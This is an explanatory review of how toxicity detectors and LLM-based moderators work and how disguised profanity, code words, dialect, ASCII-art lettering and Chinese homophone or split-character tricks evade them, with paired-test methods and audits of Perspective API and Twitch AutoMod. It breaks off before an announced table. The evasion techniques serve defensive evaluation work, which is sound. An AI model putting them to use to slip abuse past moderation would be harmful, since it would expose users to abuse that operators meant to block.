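# Slang, dialect and disguised profanity in toxicity detection and text detoxification

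## How toxicity detectors work and which kinds of writing defeat them

A toxicity detector is software that takes a comment, chat message or post and returns a label or score indicating whether the text is rude, insulting, threatening or hateful. Website operators use detectors to block messages or queue them for a human moderator. AI companies use them to remove toxic text from the material on which they train language models (training-data filtering). Detoxification software rewrites a toxic message to remove the abuse but keep the meaning. These uses share no single definition of toxicity. In practice, the people who label the data or write the rules decide what counts as toxic.

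Toxicity detectors miss abuse that most readers would recognise and flag messages that are harmless. Both errors are common when people depart from standard spelling and vocabulary, for example by putting an asterisk in a swear word, using an insult that only one fan community uses, or writing a friendly sentence in a dialect that the training data hardly contained. The errors matter more as platforms leave more moderation to software. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital-rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) describe automation as a permanent part of how platforms govern speech, where it once had a fairly limited role in tasks such as spam filtering and keyword blocking.

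Three designs of toxicity detector are still in use: keyword filters, classifiers trained on labelled examples, and large language models that receive the moderation rules as text. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) traces their arrival in that order. Some operators run several in sequence. The mild insult "You are an idiot" and its disguised form, "You are an id*ot", are enough to show how each design works and where it has trouble.

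### Matching against a lexicon

A lexicon-based detector compares each message with a lexicon, a list of offensive words and phrases, and flags the message if anything matches. The chat platform Discord describes this kind of filter in its guide for community moderators. Moderators can set up three filters of their own, with up to 1,000 keywords each. Matching ignores capitalization but is otherwise exact, including spaces, so the keyword "Test Filter" catches "test filter" but misses "testfilter". If "idiot" is on the list, the filter catches "You are an IDIOT" but misses "You are an id*ot", because exact matching treats "id*ot" as a different string, no closer to "idiot" than "artist" is.

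Moderators can loosen the match with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any run of letters, but harmless words then match too. Discord gives the example of the keyword "\*cat\*", which flags "scathing" and "locate". A pattern that matches every word beginning with "id" catches "id*ot", but also "idea" and "identity". Such false matches are known as the Scunthorpe problem, after the English town whose residents could not open AOL accounts in April 1996 because the town's name contains an obscene word. Matching words against a lexicon also fails to separate insults from reports of them. "He called me an idiot" triggers the same entry as the insult itself, which is why Discord suggests exempting channels where members need to discuss slurs.

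Still, the method is fast and needs little computing power. Unlike the two more complicated designs, it also lets a moderator see exactly which entry caused a flag.

### Splitting the text into tokens and scoring it

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a list. People label thousands of messages as toxic or harmless, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits the labels. *HABERTOR* (2020), a hate speech detector, writes the resulting function as f(s) = P(y = 1 | s), where s is the sequence of words in the message and the output, between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability that the message is hateful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the rules for what counts as toxic. Training infers them from what the flagged examples have in common, so changing the rules means retraining the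 classifier.

Scoring a message takes four steps:

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model takes as single units of input.
2. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers according to the neighbouring tokens.
3. It combines them into one score.
4. The operator compares the score with a threshold and acts on anything above it.

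Masking a letter disrupts detection at the first step, when the tokenizer splits the text into pieces. Most tokenizers make a rough split before looking anything up in their vocabulary. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares fourteen tokenizers, reports that the one for BERT (a Google model that many classifiers build on) splits at spaces and punctuation, while the one for OpenAI's GPT-2 also splits where letters meet digits. A common word like "idiot" stays whole or breaks into pieces that occur often in the training data. The asterisk in "id*ot" is punctuation, so both tokenizers split the word into "id", "*" and "ot". The first piece mostly appears in text about identity cards, and the last is hardly a word. Replacing the letter with a digit, as in "id1ot", would force the split in GPT-2 but not in BERT, which would then divide the word into pieces from its vocabulary. Typing errors have the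 same effect. *TokSuite* gives the example of "doctor", a single token in GPT-2, which becomes "doct" and "ro" when someone types "doctro".

Word pieces were meant to help models handle masked words. Older models with a vocabulary of whole words had no entry for them, and Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing*, cite several studies in which software ignored such words or treated them as unknown. *HABERTOR* recommends word pieces for rare words, including deliberately misspelled abuse. This is better than discarding the word, but small spelling changes still disturb the token sequence considerably. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this effect across five families of tokenizer. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7. Corrupting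 a given percentage of characters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as corrupting the same percentage of words.

For the same amount of token disturbance, deleting a word shifted the model's internal representation about three times as far as respelling one, so the fragments of a respelled word evidently keep part of its meaning. But Tao and colleagues scattered their errors at random over ordinary English text, whereas a person who masks a word picks the one that carries the insult. Masking could well damage a toxicity score more than random typing errors suggest. A character-level model, which takes single characters or bytes instead of tokens, avoids the fragmentation and held up better in the same experiments.

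Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier scores the plain sentence 0.92 and the masked one 0.55, and that the site flags everything above 0.7. The site catches the plain insult but misses the masked one. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch both, but it would also flag every harmless message that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Unlike a lexicon, the classifier also uses the rest of the sentence. "You are an" followed by an odd word may raise the score a little, even when the odd word itself contributes nothing.

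### Giving a language model the rules

In the newest design, which Palla and colleagues call policy-as-prompt, the operator writes the rules in ordinary language and sends them to a large language model along with each message. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an input that combines a task instruction, the policy and the content in one text. The model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning, and the operator applies a threshold to the probability, much as they would with a classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models, works similarly. The *gpt-oss-safeguard* page in Mozilla.ai's documentation describes a minimal version in which the policy is the model's standing instruction and the reply ends in VIOLATION or SAFE.

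A policy might consist of two sentences: "Members may not insult one another. Quoting an insult in order to report it is allowed." Given this policy, the model should flag "You are an idiot" as a violation but not "He called me an idiot". Nobody has to label thousands of examples first, and editing the policy changes the rules.

The masked version reaches a language model in fragments too, because these models also use tokenizers. But web text is full of masked swearing, and "You are an id*ot" leaves few candidates for the missing letter, so a capable model will usually work out the word from context. A heavier mask in a two-word message is harder because it may fit several words. Nozza and Hovy found one paper that masked the same word in two ways, and remark that a reader could take the second for "putty". Even if the model restores the word correctly, it may misjudge the message, since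 "You are an id*ot" is affectionate between old friends and the message alone does not show who is speaking to whom. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, reports that language models are dramatically less accurate where context is critical, as with satire or reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility), and that they perform poorly in languages with little training data.

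Palla and colleagues warn that small changes to a policy's punctuation, or replacing its paragraphs with bullet points, can noticeably alter a model's decisions. A large labelled dataset has enough examples to dilute individual mistakes, but a prompt has no comparable protection. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that prompting a model with a policy is not stable enough on its own. Disguised words add to the problem because a policy that forbids profanity may not mention whether "sh*t" counts, and the model may not decide the same way each time.

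OpenAI concedes that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run easily on everything a platform publishes, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a similar reasoning model should examine. Wisniak describes the same arrangement for platforms, with simple systems handling easy cases and passing on the hard ones. This saves money, but if the small classifier scores "id*ot" as harmless, the message never reaches the model that could have recognized the insult. A buyer who tests only the language model will therefore overestimate how much the whole system catches.

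### What the detector lacks

Difficult inputs, whether tricks or accidents, are easier to handle when sorted by what the detector would need to judge them correctly.

Disguised spelling alters the form of a familiar offensive word. Masking hides or replaces some of the letters ("sh*t"), and character substitution swaps letters for digits, symbols or look-alikes ("sh1t"). Some writers put dots or spaces between the letters, or use a different word that sounds the same. People who know the offensive word recognise it at once, so the text still contains the information software needs to try to restore the standard spelling before scoring, a step called normalisation.

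A code word is an ordinary word or emoji that a group uses in a sense outsiders do not share. Because nothing is misspelled, correcting the spelling does not reveal the hidden meaning. New slang poses the same difficulty until it is common enough to appear in the training data. A tokenizer can also lose an emoji before the classifier has a chance to interpret it. When *TokSuite* replaced "Japan" with the Japanese flag, the tokenizers of two older multilingual models, one of them a version of BERT, had no entry for the flag and replaced it with an "unknown" marker. A classifier built on such a tokenizer cannot distinguish between the emoji that the tokenizer lacks.

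A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own grammar and vocabulary. Its speakers are not disguising anything, but detectors flag their harmless text and miss their abuse when the training data contains too little of their speech or labellers from elsewhere misjudged it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from Perspective API, Google's free toxicity scorer. The API flagged African-American English disproportionately, and it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97.

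The term "algospeak", for wording changed so that people understand it and automated moderation does not, covers both respelling and code, which need different remedies. A single message can also present two problems at once, such as a missing letter and an unfamiliar regional word. Nozza and Hovy invite native speakers of English to identify masked insults in Danish, German and Italian, where restoring the missing letter requires knowing the regional word.

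How much falls into each group depends on the community. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) offers a rare count, from Chinese fans of otome games (romance games made mainly for women) on the microblog Weibo. Nearly 40% of the toxic passages used some form of disguise:

- community slang and memes, 26.49% of all toxic passages
- abbreviations of Chinese words in Latin letters, such as "sb" for *shabi* (idiot), 6.58%
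- characters that sound or look like the intended ones, 5.03%
- emoji, 1.79%

Restoring the spelling perfectly would therefore help detect fewer than a third of the disguised passages, because the rest depended on meanings that the fans shared. The study covers only one fandom on one platform, so its findings may not hold elsewhere. If Weibo's own filters had already removed some of the plainly worded abuse, the disguised share would also look larger than it was. Posts with disguised abuse drew more comments, an average of 26.76 compared with 8.37 for direct abuse. The paper takes this to mean that moderation misses the most visible toxicity, but comment counts alone cannot show what the moderators missed.

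### Why people write this way

Some people respell insults to get them past a filter, but evasion is far from the only motive. *Ghmerti at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020), which describes an entry in a competition for detecting offensive tweets, gives two reasons for distorting a swear word: to escape detection systems and to make the word less rude.

Researchers also mask profanity out of politeness. Nozza and Hovy surveyed 150 computational linguistics papers that reported profanities and found authors masking words to spare their readers, but inconsistently. They always used asterisks, but some hid the first vowel, while others hid two letters or nearly the whole word. This masking was not meant to fool software, but it still makes words hard for both people and programs to recover. Schools do not teach swear words, so readers who learned English as a foreign language may not know what the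 asterisks hide. Nozza and Hovy, who are not native speakers, say they have had this trouble themselves.

A good deal of the writing that defeats toxicity detectors comes from habit. Someone who has used a platform with a strict filter may keep writing "sh*t" on one without a filter, and people who write in dialect are mostly just writing the way they talk. Slang also marks who belongs to a group. A fan community's private insults exclude outsiders whether or not a moderator is watching, and a reclaimed slur can signal solidarity between people who would take it as an attack from anyone else.

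Disguising a swear word is poor evidence of hostility, and a detector that treats every asterisk as an attempt to evade detection will penalize people who were trying to be considerate. Whether a masked swear word should count the same as a plain one is a policy decision. The operator needs to make it before measuring the detector's performance, because it determines which results count as errors.

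### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose that a detector processes 1,000 comments, of which human labellers consider 100 toxic. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- **Recall** is the share of toxic comments that the detector catches: 60 of 100, or 60%.
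- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless comments that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic: 60 of 105, or 57%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.59. It is high only when both are high.

Neither recall nor the false positive rate can measure a detector's quality alone. A detector that flags everything has 100% recall, and one that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. In this example, a detector that flagged nothing would also be 90% accurate, because 900 of the 1,000 comments are harmless. Any threshold trades missed toxic comments against false positives, so a vendor who quotes a single figure has left out part of that tradeoff.

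The overall recall of 60% and false positive rate of 5% are correct, but they also hide large differences between kinds of comments. If dialect speakers wrote 100 of the 900 harmless comments and received 25 of the 45 false alarms, their false positive rate is 25%, while everyone else's is 2.5%. If 30 of the toxic comments used disguised spelling and the detector caught 6 of them, recall is 20% on disguised abuse and 77% on plain abuse.

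Precision also depends on how much of the sample is toxic. If recall and false positive rate stayed the same, a detector with 92% precision on a test set that was half toxic would have about 11% precision on a site where one comment in a hundred was toxic. Benchmark results on balanced data can therefore make a detector look far more reliable than it will be in moderation.

Some deployed systems both delete harmless posts and miss harmful ones. EFF cites internal Meta documents, leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which showed that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time and also failed in many instances to detect hate speech. The 77 percent could mean that 77 percent of the deletions were mistakes, which describes precision, or that the algorithms deleted 77 percent of all the nonviolent Arabic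 posts they examined, which is a false positive rate. Both would be alarming, but the second would be much worse.

### Perspective API

Much of the research on these failures either tests Perspective API or uses it to measure something else. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free online service. A program sends it a short text and gets back scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and related attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* was among the publishers that used it for reader comments. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports, citing Jigsaw's engineering lead, that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

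Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with other detectors, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued Perspective itself. It was free, fast and easy to use, and it covered 18 languages. Once enough researchers had adopted it, others needed it for comparison.

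For its Perspective service, Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive others out of the conversation. The labelling instructions were looser and let labellers mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone. The service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, without the surrounding conversation. A score of 0.7 does not mean that a comment has a 70% chance of being toxic on a real site, because Jigsaw scaled the scores to a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Researchers nevertheless classified texts as toxic using thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting which threshold they chose. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts some time later, the number that counted as toxic had fallen by 49%. Two papers that both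 report "Perspective toxicity" may therefore have used effectively different measures.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can still make comparisons on those texts after the closure, but they won't be able to score new sentences, including any with new disguised spellings.

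None of the substitutes is an exact replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and covers seven languages. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its categories are fixed and the company can change the underlying model. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, downloadable models from Meta and Google, accept a written policy, so whoever writes the prompt defines toxicity.

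## Testing a detector on masked and misspelled words

A tester can measure how much a disguise weakens a detector by scoring the same message twice, once in plain spelling and once disguised. If the detector flags "You are an idiot" but not "You are an id\*ot", the asterisk caused the miss, because the rest of the message is identical. A paired test repeats this comparison over a few hundred messages. The tester doesn't need to know how the detector works, so a buyer can run the test as easily as a developer.

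### Building the pairs

1. Collect toxic messages, preferably from the site that will use the detector, and have people label them under that site's rules.
2. Make a second version of each message that differs only in the spelling of the offensive word.
3. Show the disguised versions to people who have not seen the plain ones, and discard any that most of them cannot read.
4. Add harmless messages with similar spellings.
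5. Score everything at the threshold the site will use. Compare recall on the plain and disguised toxic messages, and measure the false positive rate on the harmless ones.

Tests of a detector should disguise the word that carries the insult. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test of Chinese moderation with altered characters, found that disguising the words on which the judgement depends consistently harmed moderation more than disguising the words around them.

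Step 3 is needed because a badly mangled word can get past a detector without insulting anyone. If readers cannot work out the phrase either, the detector's failure is weak evidence about moderation, as *SinoGlyphBench* also argues. The readers should know the site's language and slang.

The harmless messages show whether the detector flags text only because its spelling is odd. They might include typing errors, stretched words such as "brooooo", and asterisks used for emphasis or multiplication. If the site's policy allows friendly swearing, some masked examples of it belong here too.

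### Reporting the loss with an interval

Suppose that 200 pairs give the following result (the numbers are invented).

| | Disguised version flagged | Disguised version missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version flagged | 105 | 65 | 170 |
| Plain version missed | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Recall fell from 85% to 55% when the words were disguised. The detector missed 25 messages in both spellings, so handling disguises better would not help with those. It caught 65 messages only in the plain spelling. Another 5 were caught only when disguised, perhaps because the odd spelling itself raised the score.

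Another sample of 200 messages would give a slightly different loss, so the result should have a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 samples out of 100. With b pairs lost and c gained out of n, the loss is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here the loss is 30 percentage points and the standard error is 3.6 points, so the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 23 to 37 points.

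For a single rate, such as recall on the disguised messages alone, the Wilson interval works even with small samples and with rates near 0 or 100%. With rate p, n messages and z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Each kind of disguise needs its own result, because an average over several kinds depends on how many examples of each the tester included.

### Disguises from programs and disguises from people

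Many test sets use disguises that a program made by swapping, deleting or inserting letters. These are easy to produce, but people may not write that way. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) took the disguises in *NoisyHate* from social media instead. They started with reader comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels. In each comment, a BERT classifier identified a word whose removal changed the toxicity score considerably, and a program replaced that word with an altered spelling that somebody had used online, though not in that comment.

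Some of these spellings carry a meaning that random letter-swapping would be unlikely to produce. In "repubLIEcan", the capitals spell "LIE", an accusation that is lost if the detector lowercases its input.

Crowd workers accepted 1,339 of the 2,120 sentences the program produced. They rejected more than 30% of the disguises with missing letters or special characters, compared with about 11% of those like "repubLIEcan". The workers saw each disguised sentence beside its plain version, which made it easier to understand, so some of the accepted sentences might still confuse someone who saw only the disguised version in a chat.

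At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective API caught 81.4% of the plain sentences and 67.2% of the disguised ones. A model based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, caught the most plain sentences (91.5%) but no more of the disguised ones than BERT, which caught 55.7%. Perspective had the lowest recall on the plain sentences but the highest on the disguised ones.

Ye and colleagues also retested four sentences that earlier researchers had used to fool Perspective, all with machine-made disguises. An extra letter in "idiot" had cut one sentence's score from 0.84 to 0.20, but in 2022 the misspelled sentence scored 0.88. Two of the others also scored above 0.7, and the last scored 0.55. Published disguises evidently become less effective over time, and a test that relied on these would have made Perspective look better than it was. Four sentences are too few to establish that people's disguises are harder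 to detect than a program's, though. That would require applying both kinds to the same messages.

*NoisyHate* contains no harmless sentences, so it cannot reveal whether a detector achieves its recall by flagging every strange spelling.

### HateCheck's spelling tests

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of short English test cases designed to locate a detector's weaknesses one at a time. The researchers chose its 29 tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff members at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, and eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them. "I love immigrants", for example, differs from a hateful case by one word. Most cases come from templates that insert the names of seven groups into the same sentence. Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers removed disputed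 cases and all others from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

Five of the tests use altered spelling. *HateCheck* labels all their cases hateful, so accuracy on them equals recall. The table gives the 2020 results for two BERT models and two commercial detectors, Perspective and SiftNinja. The first row, plain statements of hatred, is a baseline.

| Test | Cases | BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
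|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements of hatred | 140 | 88.6%, 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 133 | 69.9%, 58.6% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Letters missing | 140 | 59.3%, 47.9% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Spaces between words missing | 141 | 68.1%, 51.1% | 80.1% | 13.5% |
| Spaces added within words | 173 | 43.9%, 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 173 | 48.0%, 43.9% | 68.2% | 16.2% |

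SiftNinja caught more of the hateful statements with added spaces than of the plain ones, but it missed nearly all of both, which shows why the baseline matters. The spelling tests, like *NoisyHate*, also have no harmless counterparts. *HateCheck* covers only abuse aimed at protected groups, so it doesn't count "You are an idiot" as hateful. A site that also forbids personal insults needs its own test messages.

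When the detector is a language model, the result also depends on the prompt. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, ran *HateCheck* on three small language models and varied the definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition affected performance differently depending on the model, so a tester should use the same prompt for the plain and disguised versions. There is no clear information about the training data of two of the models, Llama-3 and Mistral, so it may have included the test cases.

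In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song tested four current models from Chinese companies on all of *HateCheck* in September 2026. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless cases judged correctly, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. They did not publish separate results for the spelling tests, but their error analysis suggests that respelling did not make misses more likely for one model, Hy4 Preview. It missed 32 hateful statements about women, and 9 of these (28%) had altered spelling, while the spelling tests supply about 30% of all the hateful cases in *HateCheck*. The model tended to miss a plain statement and its respelled version together, and its explanation was often that the remark expressed a personal dislike. A paired test would put these cases in the "missed both" cell, where correcting the spelling cannot help.

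Large language models can usually give the standard spelling of a respelled word when prompted. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), most of the models tested did so for every word, and only the small Gemma 2-2b-it scored below 90%.

The spelling tests also exist in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts them to Arabic and Mandarin script. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) covers Southeast Asian languages, with disguised spellings for Singlish and Mandarin. Its hardest tests involved slang.

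### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

A deployed moderation tool can perform far worse than the best available models. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the adjustable chat filter that the livestreaming site Twitch offers streamers. They opened private streams so that no other users would see the messages. One automated account posted comments, a second recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod held back. The more than 107,000 comments came from four datasets. Counting repeated runs under different settings, they sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025.

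With all the discrimination filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments.

| Dataset | Contents | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Texts that people wrote to fool detectors | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Statements generated by GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets that mostly imply their hatred | 6% | 3% |
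| Overall | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless texts equally often, so a flag gave no information about whether a text was hateful. The overall figure depends on the mix of datasets, and two of the four focus on hatred expressed without slurs. Stricter settings barely helped, raising recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus only from 5.3% at the lowest active level to 6.4% at the highest.

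Twitch's AutoMod appeared to rely heavily on particular words. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive comments that it had missed, none containing a slur, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. Twitch's filters then caught all 110, but that total includes any comments that Twitch blocked for a slur before they reached AutoMod, so it doesn't measure AutoMod alone.

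The same reliance on words also led AutoMod to flag harmless speech. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases by hand and asked GPT-4o for ten acceptable uses of each, such as a statement that LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these texts at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. Because the texts share only 20 phrases, they carry less information than the same number of unrelated messages would. They were also designed to be difficult, so the 16% in the table is a better guide to how often AutoMod flags harmless text in general. Still, a community that often discusses its own identity could have a large share of its conversation blocked.

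The last experiment used 50 sensitive phrases, all of which AutoMod caught in plain spelling. GPT-4o altered each phrase in six ways. The paper's main text describes recall falling to 4%, but its appendix also lists an alteration that AutoMod never caught. The appendix gives only percentages. Assuming 50 texts in each row, they correspond to these counts:

| Alteration | Caught, out of 50 | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
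|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Respelled by sound | 21 | 42% | 29–56% |
| Spaces added | 11 | 22% | 13–35% |
| Punctuation added | 10 | 20% | 11–33% |
| Several alterations combined | 7 | 14% | 7–26% |
| Letters masked | 2 | 4% | 1–13% |
| Letters reversed | 0 | 0% | 0–7% |

For masked letters, p is 0.04 and n is 50. The Wilson interval is centered at (0.04 + 0.038)/1.077, or 7.3%, and extends 6.2 points each way, from about 1% to 13%. Even 13% would be a severe drop from 100%, but the sample is too small to rank added spaces against added punctuation.

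AutoMod still caught some very common slurs, including the n-word, in every altered form except the reversed one. The averages therefore combine a few words that it caught in almost every form with many that it rarely caught once altered, so a tester should break results down by word as well as by type of alteration.

The experiment also departs from the paired procedure in ways that could exaggerate the losses. Shukla and colleagues do not report checking whether people could read the altered phrases, and many readers would probably not recognise a reversed word in a fast-moving chat. GPT-4o wrote a new sentence for each version, so the surrounding words changed along with the spelling. The experiment also included no harmless texts with the same alterations.

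### Letters drawn from symbols

Writers can also disguise a correctly spelled phrase as ASCII art, in which keyboard symbols arranged over several lines form large letters. *Read Over the Lines* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024) introduces ToxASCII, a benchmark of 26 toxic phrases, one for each letter of the alphabet, in 269 lettering styles that the researchers judged easy to read. All ten language models they tested failed to detect the toxic phrases, as did Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service. The version published a year later, *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (2025), also reports a perfect evasion rate.

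Text-only models have difficulty because they receive the word line by line. The top line comes first, with a slice of every letter in it, and then the next line. A person sees a large "H" as two uprights and a crossbar, but the model receives the pieces of each upright far apart, connected only by their horizontal position. Tokenizers obscure that position by merging runs of spaces or symbols into single tokens.

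Ordinary character substitution was a much less reliable disguise. It evaded OpenAI's o1-preview 28% of the time, though three of the weaker models missed it every time. Some models could tell that a message contained a drawing even when they couldn't read it. GPT-4o noticed every ordinary ASCII drawing, while Mistral Nemo noticed 20%. Models that noticed a drawing often guessed that it said "hello". A site could send all such drawings, including harmless ones, to a human moderator. But most models were much worse at noticing drawings in two lettering styles that the researchers designed. These models date from 2024, so a site should repeat the test on whatever it uses now.

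### How often people use each disguise

None of these tests can estimate how common a disguise is. Ye and colleagues deliberately gave rarer disguises a better chance of selection, Shukla and colleagues used each alteration equally often, and the counts in *HateCheck* depend on its templates. The mix of disguises strongly affects overall recall. Suppose that every disguised insult on a site is either respelled by sound or has masked letters, and that AutoMod catches 42% of the respelled insults and 4% of the masked ones, as in the audit. Overall recall on disguised insults is then 38% if nine out of ten are respelled, but 8% if nine out of ten are masked.

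Real chat records also contain tactics that single-message tests leave out. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and their co-authors (2026) collected about two million messages from four games on the platform Roblox. They read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the platform's filter had blocked at least once. These users respelled words and used code words, but most often they split a message over several lines. AutoMod would probably have trouble with split messages too. When Shukla and colleagues mixed 100 harmless messages into a series of 100 hateful ones, it blocked the same 35 as before, which suggests that it judges each message alone.

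The Roblox study gives no rate for individual disguises, and its method may have removed some respellings from the data. The researchers transcribed the chat from video and removed lines that were more than 85% similar to another line, to avoid counting a message twice. "You are an idiot" and "You are an id\*ot" share 15 of their 16 characters, so this step could have removed the second attempt as a duplicate.

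Some of the 94 users tried one variant after another to see what the filter would allow. Testing on a fixed set scores each spelling once, but a persistent user needs only one success. If a detector caught 80% of disguised messages and each attempt were independent, at least one of five attempts would get through 67% of the time. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent.

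A site can estimate its own mix of disguises by having people label a random sample of messages, including those that the detector did not flag. The sample has to be large. If 1% of messages are toxic and a fifth of those use a disguise, 10,000 messages will contain about 20 disguised ones, too few to compare several kinds. User reports would supply more examples for less work, but only of disguises that somebody understood and reported.

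## Testing Chinese and Korean, where sound and script offer more disguises

A table of letter swaps, such as "1" to "i" and "@" to "a", can undo much disguised English. The table can be short because English has 26 letters and people mostly replace them with symbols of a similar shape. Chinese has thousands of characters, and a writer can choose a substitute based on sound, shape or meaning. Korean has an alphabet but groups its letters into syllable blocks, and a writer can change the letters within a block. A test set translated from English would miss most of these disguises.

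### How writers disguise a Chinese word

A Chinese character usually stands for one syllable and has its own meaning. Mandarin has only about 400 different syllables, leaving tone aside, so many characters sound alike. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the social platform RedNote. One comment has 李姐 (*li jie*, "Miss Li") in place of 理解 (*li jie*, "understand"), which is harmless wordplay. Another has 沸物 (*feiwu*, "boiling stuff") in place of 废物 (*feiwu*, "worthless trash"). Most substitutes sound only roughly like the original. The tone may differ, or *n* may replace *l*, since some dialects merge the two.

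Digits can also replace words or syllables that sound similar. "88" (*ba ba*) means "bye-bye", and "3" (*san*) can stand for the first syllable of *shabi* ("idiot"). A table of English character substitutions would turn that "3" into an "e".

Writers can abbreviate Mandarin words using pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, point out that "SR" can stand for either *sheng ri* ("birthday") or *sha ren* ("to kill someone"), so only the context shows which one the writer meant.

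Other disguises rely on shape. A writer can replace the character 树 ("tree") with its three parts side by side, 木又寸. *SinoGlyphBench* gives the example of 加 ("add"), which a writer can split into 力口 or imitate with two Japanese letters, カロ. Emoji can also replace a word by meaning, like a banana emoji for "banana", or by sound, when the picture's name sounds like the intended word.

A Chinese swap table would have to list every character's sound-alikes, and most characters in a harmless message have some. For example, 大厦避风了 means "this building is sheltered from the wind", but when read aloud, as *da sha bi feng le*, it also means "this idiot has gone crazy". All five characters are ordinary, so there is no odd symbol to reveal the insult.

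*ToxiCloakCN* (2024), an earlier test with sound-alikes and emoji, traces the habit of disguising words to heavy censorship by word list. In *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe a mixture of puns, emoji and split characters that began around 2015 as a way to vent and avoid censorship. Young people now use it for jokes and everyday remarks as well, so a Chinese test set needs harmless disguised messages as much as toxic ones.

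### Eight alterations of the same sentences

Yang and colleagues built a dataset named CNTP to compare kinds of disguise on the same sentences. They started with 2,533 toxic sentences and had GPT-4o-mini pick out the offensive words, which it did correctly 98.6% of the time. They altered those words in eight ways, changing 28% of each sentence's characters on average. Four native speakers rated the altered sentences for readability, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 3 out of 5. This left 20,087 sentences, about 2,500 for each kind of disguise.

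Nine language models judged them. The table gives their average recall with instructions in Chinese, alongside the lowest- and highest-scoring models.

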